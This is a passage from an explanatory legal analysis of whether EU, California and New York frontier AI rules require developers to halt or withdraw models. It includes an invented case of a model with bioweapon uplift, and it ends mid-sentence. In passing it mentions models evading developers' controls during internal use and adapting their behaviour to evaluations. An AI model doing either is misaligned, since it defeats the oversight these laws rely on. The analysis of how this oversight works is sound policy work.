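# Whether domestic frontier AI laws ever require developers to halt deployment

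## How to tell whether a law requires a halt

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union has had such rules in its AI Act since August 2025. California followed with SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois, South Korea and China have their own rules. Much of this law requires developers to assess severe risks, write down how they handle them, and publish or file the result.

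A duty to halt is a legal obligation not to release a model, or to restrict or withdraw one already released. Identifying such a duty in a statute takes care, because legislators seldom use the word "halt" and some rules that stop a release have nothing to do with danger.

### Training, internal use, release and withdrawal

Developers train a model by passing a very large body of data through a program that adjusts billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs become useful. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The developer's own staff usually use it first, to write code or to help build its successor. Release gives outsiders access, either through an app or paid online service that keeps the weights on the developer's machines, or through publication of the weights for anyone to download. Withdrawal ends that access. The developer can withdraw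 a hosted model by switching off the service, but nobody can recall weights that others have already copied.

A model poses different dangers before and after release. Before release, a thief can steal its weights, and a model in internal use may evade its developer's controls. A law that covers only release addresses neither of these risks. But release lets the public misuse a model, and a state can regulate sales to its own residents more easily than a training run elsewhere.

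Whether a law requires a halt to deployment depends heavily on how it defines "deploy." SB 53 defines it as making a frontier model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation (signed text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally without deploying it. SB 53 has separate requirements for internal use. Large developers must cover it in their safety frameworks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

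As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined deploying a model as using it or making it foreseeably available to others, except for training, evaluation or compliance with other laws. This included the developer's own everyday use. The amended act uses California's narrower definition. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code through which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, covers developing models, making them available on the market and using them.

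### Which models and developers the laws cover

Legislators measure models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, which puts it in the act's category for the most capable models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice say they had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, and warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

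California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. In both states, a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Smaller ones must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents. The original New York bill instead covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The European category has no revenue test, though the Code allows small firms to report in less detail.

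### Five forms of a duty to halt

A law can stop a release in any of these ways:

1. A ban tied to a level of risk. The original New York State Senate bill, for example, forbade a large developer to deploy a model where that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".
2. A rule to proceed only if the developer finds the risk acceptable. Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's Code is the model here.
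3. A duty to obey one's own published framework. SB 53 obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one.
4. A procedural bar, which forbids deployment until the developer has filed a document, paid a fee or obtained an approval, whatever the model's risk. Under the amended act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the running costs paid.
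5. An order from an authority or a court. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act, model recalls among them, date from 2 August 2026 under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025); the US export order of June 2026 also belongs here.

A ban and a proceed-only rule can look alike, but they work differently when a developer concludes that its model is safe enough and the regulator disagrees. Under a ban, the regulator can argue in court that the risk was in fact unreasonable, and the developer's opinion is only evidence. Under a proceed-only rule, the developer appears to have complied by making the determination the rule calls for, so the regulator has to challenge that determination by showing that the tests were weak or the criteria badly chosen. The European Commission's Code leaves the first judgement to the company but gives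 the regulator some grounds for a challenge. A signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, leave a safety margin for poor testing and for safeguards that users get round, and justify its conclusion in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A law that requires a developer to follow its own framework requires a halt only if the framework does. If the developer has promised to withhold any model above a certain threshold, it has a legal duty to do so, but if it has promised only a senior-level review, it only has to hold the review. The developer can also rewrite the framework, though SB 53 then requires it to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

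Procedural bars do the least about danger, though they read like the strictest rules. The New York disclosure statement, now codified in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, identifies the company, its addresses, its principal owners and its contact persons, none of which concerns what the model can do. A developer satisfies the bar by filing and paying, and breaks the law if it forgets, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

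A power to order a halt is different, because the developer has no duty to stop until someone issues the order. The power may go unused for years, but it is still a risk to plan for.

### Where the risk thresholds came from

The idea that a model must not cross a certain threshold without better protection came largely from the companies. Developers began to write safety frameworks that described which capabilities would be dangerous, how to test for them, and what the company would do if it found them. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53 (GovBuddy text), which state that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

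The frameworks became something like an international norm at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. AGORA, a policy archive, holds an unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would develop and deploy further only if it assessed that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. The strongest commitment covers extreme cases. If no safeguard can bring a model's risk under the thresholds, the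 signatories promise "not to develop or deploy" it at all.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who later co-chaired the drafting of the EU Code, welcomed the companies' commitments to halt their models. The commitments cover development as well as deployment, so they are broader than either state's present definition of "deploy". But they are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds with outside input, including from its home government "as appropriate". The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as long as they gave a public explanation.

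At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But the rules that followed mostly kept the Seoul arrangement, in which companies choose their own thresholds. A signatory of the EU Code defines its own systemic risk tiers, and SB 53 refers to the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". New York's original bill included a statutory standard, but the legislature later removed it.

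### Five questions to put to any text

Whether a law requires a halt depends on which activity it covers, what standard it sets, who judges whether the developer has met that standard and when, and what follows a breach.

Standards vary in the harm they name and in the degree of risk they tolerate. New York's original bill used the term "critical harm", which it defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model's own unsupervised, criminal conduct. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Although the newer definition has a lower casualty threshold, it does not create a duty to halt. It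 mainly determines what a developer must assess, disclose and manage, whereas the older definition came with a prohibition on deployment.

The developer, an agency or a court may judge whether a halt is required, and often they do so one after another. The most important judgment is the one that counts on the day of release. If the law leaves that judgment to the developer and lets an authority object only afterwards, the model may already be in use when the authority objects.

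A rule can also fail because of its timing. Under SB 53 the transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer may publish it at the moment of release, before any official has had time to read it. Rules that apply only at release also leave a gap afterwards, when users discover new ways around the safeguards. The European Commission's Code addresses both problems. Signatories must complete a full assessment before placing a model on the market, and must act again if the risk becomes unacceptable or foreseeably soon will, withdrawing or recalling the model if necessary.

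It also matters whether a developer that breaches the law faces an injunction or only a fine. The original New York bill allowed the state's attorney general to seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and to ask a court for an injunction, which could have stopped deployment. The amended act's section on violations sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and does not mention injunctions. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the New York and California laws, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, puts California's cap at $1 million per violation. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, that is 0.05% of revenue. A developer could decide to pay a fine that small, though it would still have a legal duty to comply.

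### An invented test case

The following facts are invented. They describe a developer that has to decide whether to release a new model.

- The developer had $2 billion in revenue last year.
- It used 3 x 10^26 operations to train the model, and it plans to sell access in the EU, California and New York.
- In the developer's own tests the model gives expert-level help towards a biological weapon.
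- The safeguards that should block such help fail in 8% of attempts.
- The developer's published framework demands stronger safeguards than these for a model with this capability.
- A rival already sells a similar model.

The first two facts bring the developer within the scope of all three regimes. Its revenue is four times the states' revenue threshold, and the training run is three times their computing threshold and thirty times the European one. The states' definition of catastrophic risk lists expert-level help with a biological weapon, but the risk of mass casualties must also be foreseeable and material. The 8% failure rate is relevant to that test because, if attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 57% chance of getting through at least once.

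The framework creates a conflict between what the company has published and what it is about to do, which is the kind of conflict SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are best placed to catch. The rival is included because the developer may argue that holding back achieves little when customers can buy an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. The rival's product is a foundation model, so its presence on the market does not bring the developer within that exception.

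## The EU Code of Practice: proceed only if the risk is acceptable

The EU regulates the most capable models through a binding law and a voluntary code. Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Code of Practice, which developers may choose to sign, describes one way to comply with Article 55. The Code expressly requires signatories to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but it is less clear whether Article 55 ever requires a developer to hold a model back.

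Article 55(1), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires a provider to evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that stem from the model's development, sale or use. The article also covers incident reports and cybersecurity, but it doesn't state how far the provider must reduce the risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act relatively vague on this point and thought it unclear what the duty to assess and mitigate meant in practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for assessing and mitigating these risks.

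### From identifying risks to setting criteria

Before a signatory to the European Commission's Code decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must set out in its safety framework how it will make that decision, which safeguards each level of capability requires, and when it expects its models to pass the highest level they have reached so far. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

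Measure 1.2 then requires a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computation.

Every signatory must list four risks, even if it thinks them unlikely (Measure 2.1 and its appendix): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension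 during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give fundamental rights equal weight, and regards the four listed risks as mostly traditional AI safety concerns. Later in the procedure, the Code is stricter about how a signatory judges these four risks than about how it judges the rest.

For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios of how the harm could come about, gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm (Measures 2.2 to 3.4). Testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as the relevant attackers would. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a test that ends in a refusal reveals little about what someone could obtain by getting past it. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.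 Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one that already counts as safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to proceed.

Signatories may express the resulting estimate as a probability or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Two signatories could therefore assess similar models and produce results that nobody can compare.

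Measure 4.1 covers the standard for accepting risks. For each of the four listed risks, the signatory must define measurable systemic risk tiers that refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a signatory might define one tier for a model that helps a novice with some steps towards a biological weapon, a second for a model that gives expert-level help, and a third for a model that surpasses the experts. If its new model gives expert-level help, the signatory meets the requirement because the model has not reached the third tier. If a later model reaches that tier, the signatory has to define another.

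A model that reaches a tier needs the safeguards that the framework assigns to that tier, and even a very capable model's risk can be acceptable if those safeguards work. The Code uses capability to define the tiers, but the signatory must finally judge the risk with its safeguards in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a somewhat different common practice, in which developers express the acceptable level of risk mainly as capability thresholds, while mature safety-critical industries look at the risk left after mitigation.

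The signatory must also leave a safety margin that reflects the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed something, or that users get round the safeguards. Suppose that a signatory's criterion allows safeguards to fail in 1% of attempts, and that its testers get past them in 0.8%. The model meets the criterion, but a slightly better attack would push the failure rate over the limit. The Code requires the signatory to account for that possibility before it calls the risk acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't specify a figure.

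### What Measure 4.2 requires

The commitment to halt is in Measure 4.2, under which signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

The default is therefore not to release. A signatory may not place a model on the market before finishing its assessment, even if nobody has found a problem with the model. By contrast, a ban such as the one in New York's original bill lets the developer deploy unless the risk is unreasonable.

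The second paragraph of the measure applies when the risks are not acceptable, and also when it is reasonably foreseeable that they soon will not be. The signatory must then take appropriate measures before it proceeds. In particular, it will:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict its availability (through licences or usage limits, for example), withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
2. add safety or security mitigations;
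3. carry out another round of risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination.

The signatory has to do all of these things, but it has a choice within the first item. "As necessary" could mean that it must choose whichever of the four responses the risk calls for, or that it can skip all four if it thinks new safeguards will be enough. The first reading fits the measure better. A signatory that kept an unacceptably risky model on general sale while it worked on a fix would still be making the model available, which the opening sentence forbids. The Code's recitals also call for interpreting every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Even so, the signatory may not have to withdraw the model completely. If the danger comes from anonymous users, restricting access to vetted customers might be enough.

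The wording on foreseeable risk extends the duty to models that are still within their limits. For example, if a signatory learned that a new technique defeats a competitor's safeguards and will probably defeat its own within weeks, it would have to act then, before the first successful attack. The Code doesn't define "soon", but several of its requirements help signatories notice the problem. They must monitor the model after release, take account of serious incidents and near misses, and name in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would fail.

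The measure is weaker on training than its first sentence suggests. The Code requires a full assessment only by the time of release, so during a training run the signatory may have only the results of its lighter tests. The specific responses in the first item all concern the market, and none mentions pausing a training run or withdrawing a model from the company's own staff. The general rule not to proceed covers those activities, but the measure gives signatories few instructions on how to apply it to them.

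The Code's glossary defines use as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so signatories have agreed to apply the acceptance test even to models that only their employees can use. This may be more than the AI Act requires. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the Act's exceptions for scientific research and for testing and development before release, and treats whether the Act covers internal use as an open question. Internal use can go on for months before release, and Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did.

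### A stop that lasts until the next assessment

Measure 4.2 does not permanently prohibit any model. In *The GPAI Code of Practice*, Gasiola (2025) summarises the procedure as repeated mitigation until the model meets the provider's own acceptance criteria. The Code sets no minimum waiting period and no limit on attempts, so the provider can put the model on sale as soon as a proper reassessment confirms that the new safeguards work.

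The Code also has no separate rule for a model that no safeguard can make safe. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy such a model at all. Under the Code, the signatory would never meet the condition for proceeding. The practical result is much the same, an indefinite hold, as long as the signatory doesn't loosen its criteria for acceptable risk.

It may change them, however. Measure 1.3 allows a signatory to update its framework, with a changelog that describes how and why. CSET argues that because the criteria come first, providers "cannot adjust their level of tolerance flexibly ahead of deployment decisions". The text supports a weaker claim. A signatory can raise its tolerance shortly before a release, but it has to record the change, justify the new criteria and show them to the AI Office within five business days. That makes a convenient change embarrassing,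 and easier to challenge, without making it impossible. (Several companies have in fact rewritten their thresholds, as the later section on developers' own stopping rules describes.)

The requirement to stop if the risk is unacceptable can also apply after release. A signatory must repeat the full assessment and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, it must normally do so at least every six months. If a planned change to a model would trigger this requirement, the signatory must finish the assessment before customers receive the new version.

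### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

The signatory makes the first decision and then has to defend it to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the report to contain a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margin, how the company made the decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must also state whether outsiders influenced the decision.

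The last of those conditions could cause problems for a careless signatory. A company might write that its case for the risk being acceptable depends on safeguards blocking nearly all requests for help with weapons. If users later find a reliable way around those safeguards, the company will already have conceded in writing that its case has failed.

Besides the company's argument, the report to the AI Office must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. An official with enough expertise could therefore check whether the testers asked hard questions and scored the answers sensibly.

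But the AI Office does not approve the model. The signatory has to give it access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, possibly on the same day. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may provide the full report up to 15 business days after release, with an interim version containing the justification in the meantime. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting, complains in *GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code requires no model-specific reporting before deployment. This is overstated, since the signatory must at least have written the report before release, but ALLAI is right that regulators may have had no chance to read it by then.

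Whether they can read it closely afterwards depends on staff. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and worried that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier developments. If the office lacks people who can find flaws in a company's tests, the company's own judgement will usually stand.

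### How much freedom the signatory has

The Code limits the signatory's discretion partly through definitions. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a measure is not appropriate merely because it is convenient. "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept as best at a given time. "State of the art" goes beyond that to the forefront of research, governance and technology. If all the large developers relaxed their standards together, best practice would fall too, but research by universities and government institutes could keep the state of the art where it was.

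These terms constrain a signatory's methods much more than its tolerance for risk. Experts can say whether a company used the best available test of biological capability, but they have no comparable way to establish how much additional epidemic risk a developer may accept in return for a useful product. Since the Code requires the whole framework to be state of the art, the AI Office could argue that a company's criteria fall short if they are far looser than those of other developers. But that argument relies on comparison with other companies, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that relying on shifting baselines may let the absolute risk rise undetected across the industry.

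The Code lets a signatory reduce its testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Models that were on the market before the Code appeared can serve as references without having gone through its assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. This limits how far the new model's risk can exceed the reference model's, but an old model that nobody examined carefully is still a poor measure of safety.

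ALLAI's main objection is that all systemic risks are unacceptable, and it does not want commercial companies to decide otherwise. If companies must make that decision, it wants them to show what public benefit justifies the release. It also welcomed the removal of an "unacceptable risk" threshold that had appeared in earlier drafts. Those drafts recommended intervention only if a model was projected to reach the threshold and no effective mitigation existed, which ALLAI considered too late.

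The demand for no systemic risk at all is hard to square with the AI Act, which creates and regulates a category of models with systemic risk. A rule that allowed none of that risk would ban the whole category. But the objection to letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable is strong, and it does not depend on a zero-risk standard, because a government could set a tolerable level above zero and require every company to meet it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly worry in *Regulating AI Agents* that extensive provider discretion and industry involvement in setting standards could dilute the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

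CSET defends the chapter by comparing it with companies' earlier practice. In 2025 it reported that acceptable risk thresholds were almost universally undefined, which left providers to decide at the moment of deployment how much risk to impose on society. A company that must write down and justify its thresholds has less discretion. CSET's main reservation is that signatories publish only summaries, and only when that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a signatory has applied its criteria strictly, which leaves the AI Office as almost the only check.

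### Legal force and signatories

The Code is voluntary, and its opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. CSET and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* both write that signatories benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a developer that adheres to the Code complies with the Act. If this presumption exists, the Code's wording implies that the Commission can rebut it.

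The European Commission offers developers that sign the Code a different form of supervision. According to its *General FAQ*, it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Developers that do not sign must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can leave at any time but then loses the advantages of signing.

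A signatory that ignores Measure 4.2 has therefore not necessarily broken the AI Act. The Commission would still have to show that the lapse breached Article 55, by arguing that a developer fails to mitigate a risk when it releases a model it has itself found unacceptably risky. That should not be difficult in a clear case. It would be much harder if the signatory had found the risk acceptable on weak grounds, because the dispute would then be about the quality of the tests and criteria.

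The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. xAI has signed only that chapter, so it has accepted Measure 4.2 but must show compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means. The Commission notes that new signatories may take time to appear on the list.

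Meta refused to sign in 2025. According to ALLAI, it cited concerns that participation could harm AI innovation in Europe. Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, which both signed the Seoul commitments, are also absent from the list of signatories. Article 55 applies to these companies whenever they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

### Whether Article 55 alone requires a halt

Unlike Measure 4.2, Article 55(1) requires the provider to mitigate the risks without mentioning an acceptable level of risk or a decision to withhold the model. The Act does use an acceptable level as a standard for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as access to education. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the risk management rules for those systems, in Article 9, aim to keep the residual risk at an acceptable level. A developer's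 lawyer would argue that the drafters therefore left this standard out of Article 55 deliberately, and that a provider that has reduced a risk has mitigated it, even if a lot of risk remains.

On the other hand, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from placing a model on the market. If the available safeguards barely reduce such a risk, keeping the model off the market may be the only way to mitigate it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly interprets the duty as covering the danger that a release makes biological weapons easier to develop, and describes restricting access as a typical mitigation. The Act's recitals also support this reading. In the passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they call for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and for continuous mitigation afterwards.

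The Code gives this reading some support because it cites Article 55(1) as the legal basis for the commitment that contains Measure 4.2. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But there may be other adequate ways to comply, and the Code may go beyond the legal minimum.

Scholars do not expect the Act's text to resolve such questions easily. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions it covers allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

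Article 55 probably does require a provider to hold a model back when the potential harm is very large and no lesser measure would make much difference. Otherwise, a provider could satisfy its duty to mitigate with safeguards it knows do not work. In less extreme cases, the article gives little guidance on when to stop. Non-signatories also have no equivalent of the Code's default rule that a provider may not proceed until it has determined that the risk is acceptable.

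Article 55 also does not cover every dangerous model. ESM3 is a biological model that could lower the barriers to developing weapons, but the ESM3 paper concludes that the present rules do not seem to allow regulators to classify it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Without that classification, its provider has no duty under Article 55 to restrict access.

### The test case

Suppose first that the developer in the invented case has signed the chapter. Biological weapons are on the list of risks it must assess, and its safeguards fall short of what its own framework requires. The risk is therefore unacceptable by its own criteria, so Measure 4.2 forbids a general release in the EU. The developer must withhold or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and assess it again. In the meantime, it might be able to offer the model to a small group of vetted biosecurity laboratories,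 if a proper assessment showed that the risk of that restricted version was acceptable.

The safeguards' 8% failure rate would be hard to defend even if the framework did not address it, because the safety margin has to allow for attackers who do better than the company's testers.

The rival's model does little to help the developer show that its own model's risk is acceptable. The developer may consider other models in its risk analysis, but to use the rival's model as a safe reference it would need detailed knowledge of that model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards, which a competitor is unlikely to share. The rival's model also can't serve as a safe reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable, and the developer's findings about its own similar model are such grounds.

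The developer's remaining option is to rewrite the framework so that an 8% failure rate becomes acceptable. It would have to explain the change in the changelog, justify the new criterion and defend the release in its Model Report. The AI Office would then see that the company had found its safeguards inadequate, lowered the standard and released the model. The office could object that the new criterion is neither appropriate nor state of the art, but quite possibly only after customers had started using the model.

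If the developer has not signed, Article 55(1) still requires it to assess and mitigate the biological risk, and the Commission will expect it to explain how its measures compare with the Code's. The developer could argue that safeguards which block 92% of attempts are mitigation, and that the article sets no higher standard. Its published framework would be strong evidence against it, because the company has already told the public that a model like this needs better protection. Given the scale of the possible harm, the Commission would have a good case that release breaches Article 55. But it would have to rely on a general duty to mitigate, whereas against a signatory it could start from a rule that forbids the release.

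## When the European Commission can order a model off the market

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice. It can ask a developer to withdraw a model, and it can fine developers that refuse. By early December 2026 it had sent developers several rounds of questions, but the press had reported no restriction, withdrawal or fine.

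Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor.

### From questions to a withdrawal

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss how a company assesses and mitigates risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these informal talks "a first tool of choice". The AI Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient.

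The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the provider "shall supply the information requested".

The AI Office can also test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows an evaluation to check compliance when the information the office has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The office does not have to send questions first when it is investigating systemic risks.

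Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers may demand the model's weights and source code, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this in its comments on the draft, because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

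The AI Office may, but need not, hold a structured dialogue with the provider before any of these steps. If, in a dialogue just before a request for measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering remedies without a finding that they broke the law.

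The power to take a model off the market comes from the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

1. comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
2. implement mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level;
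3. restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

### What the Commission must show

On the wording alone, the Commission has to show less to order a model's withdrawal than to request mitigation. Mitigation requires an evaluation and a "serious and substantiated concern", but those conditions appear only in the second item. The third item, which covers withdrawal, has no condition of its own, so the Commission only has to show that withdrawal is necessary and appropriate.

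This result is odd, and a developer's lawyer would argue that the legislators cannot have intended it. Christoph presents withdrawal as the most extreme measure, for non-compliance or serious systemic risk, and the Wilson Sonsini lawyers also reserve it for serious cases. But the gap is useful because evaluations take time. If criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals, the Commission could act on incident reports without waiting for an evaluation.

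An order must still be "necessary and appropriate." EU courts generally expect an authority to choose the least burdensome measure that will work, so the Commission would have to explain why better safeguards or limiting access to vetted customers would not be enough. To do that convincingly, it would probably need evidence about as strong as an evaluation provides, so the missing condition removes a procedural step more than it reduces the proof required.

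The first item also leaves out Article 55, so if a provider fails to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Commission has to use the second or third item, or go straight to a fine.

### Whether a provider must comply with a "request"

A Commission request to withdraw a model works in law as an order backed by a fine. Article 93 never states that a provider must comply with such a request, whereas Article 91 expressly requires an answer to requests for information. But Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". A company that kept selling its model after receiving a written request to withdraw it would have trouble arguing that its failure was neither intentional nor negligent.

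The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. EUR 15 million is higher only for companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million. The test-case developer had $2 billion in revenue, so its maximum is $60 million. That is 60 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, but only about 11 days of the company's revenue, so a developer with a very profitable model could be tempted to pay.

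A company that kept refusing might have to pay more than once, but the Act is unclear. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators use to charge a company for each day it fails to comply, but only in a sentence on how to set the amount. The article expressly grants only a power to fine. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing to provide information or access, but the current text sets the same maximum for every kind of breach.

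Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages, and can access the Commission's file. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

A provider can also object to the request. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, including a statement of the exact grounds and normally at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, except in urgent cases. Under the EU treaties, a company can ask the EU courts to annul a measure that has legal effects for it, usually within two months. The Commission might argue that a request has no such effects, but the threat of a fine makes that argument hard to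 sustain. A challenge would not automatically suspend the request, so the provider would have to ask the court for a suspension or keep the model off the market while it waited.

### Acting before the model is on the market

Withdrawal and recall only make sense for a model that is already available. Restricting a model's availability could include stopping a launch, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used "for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If an unreleased model does not yet meet that definition, Article 93 does not apply to it.

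The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, contains a more direct power. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs two things:

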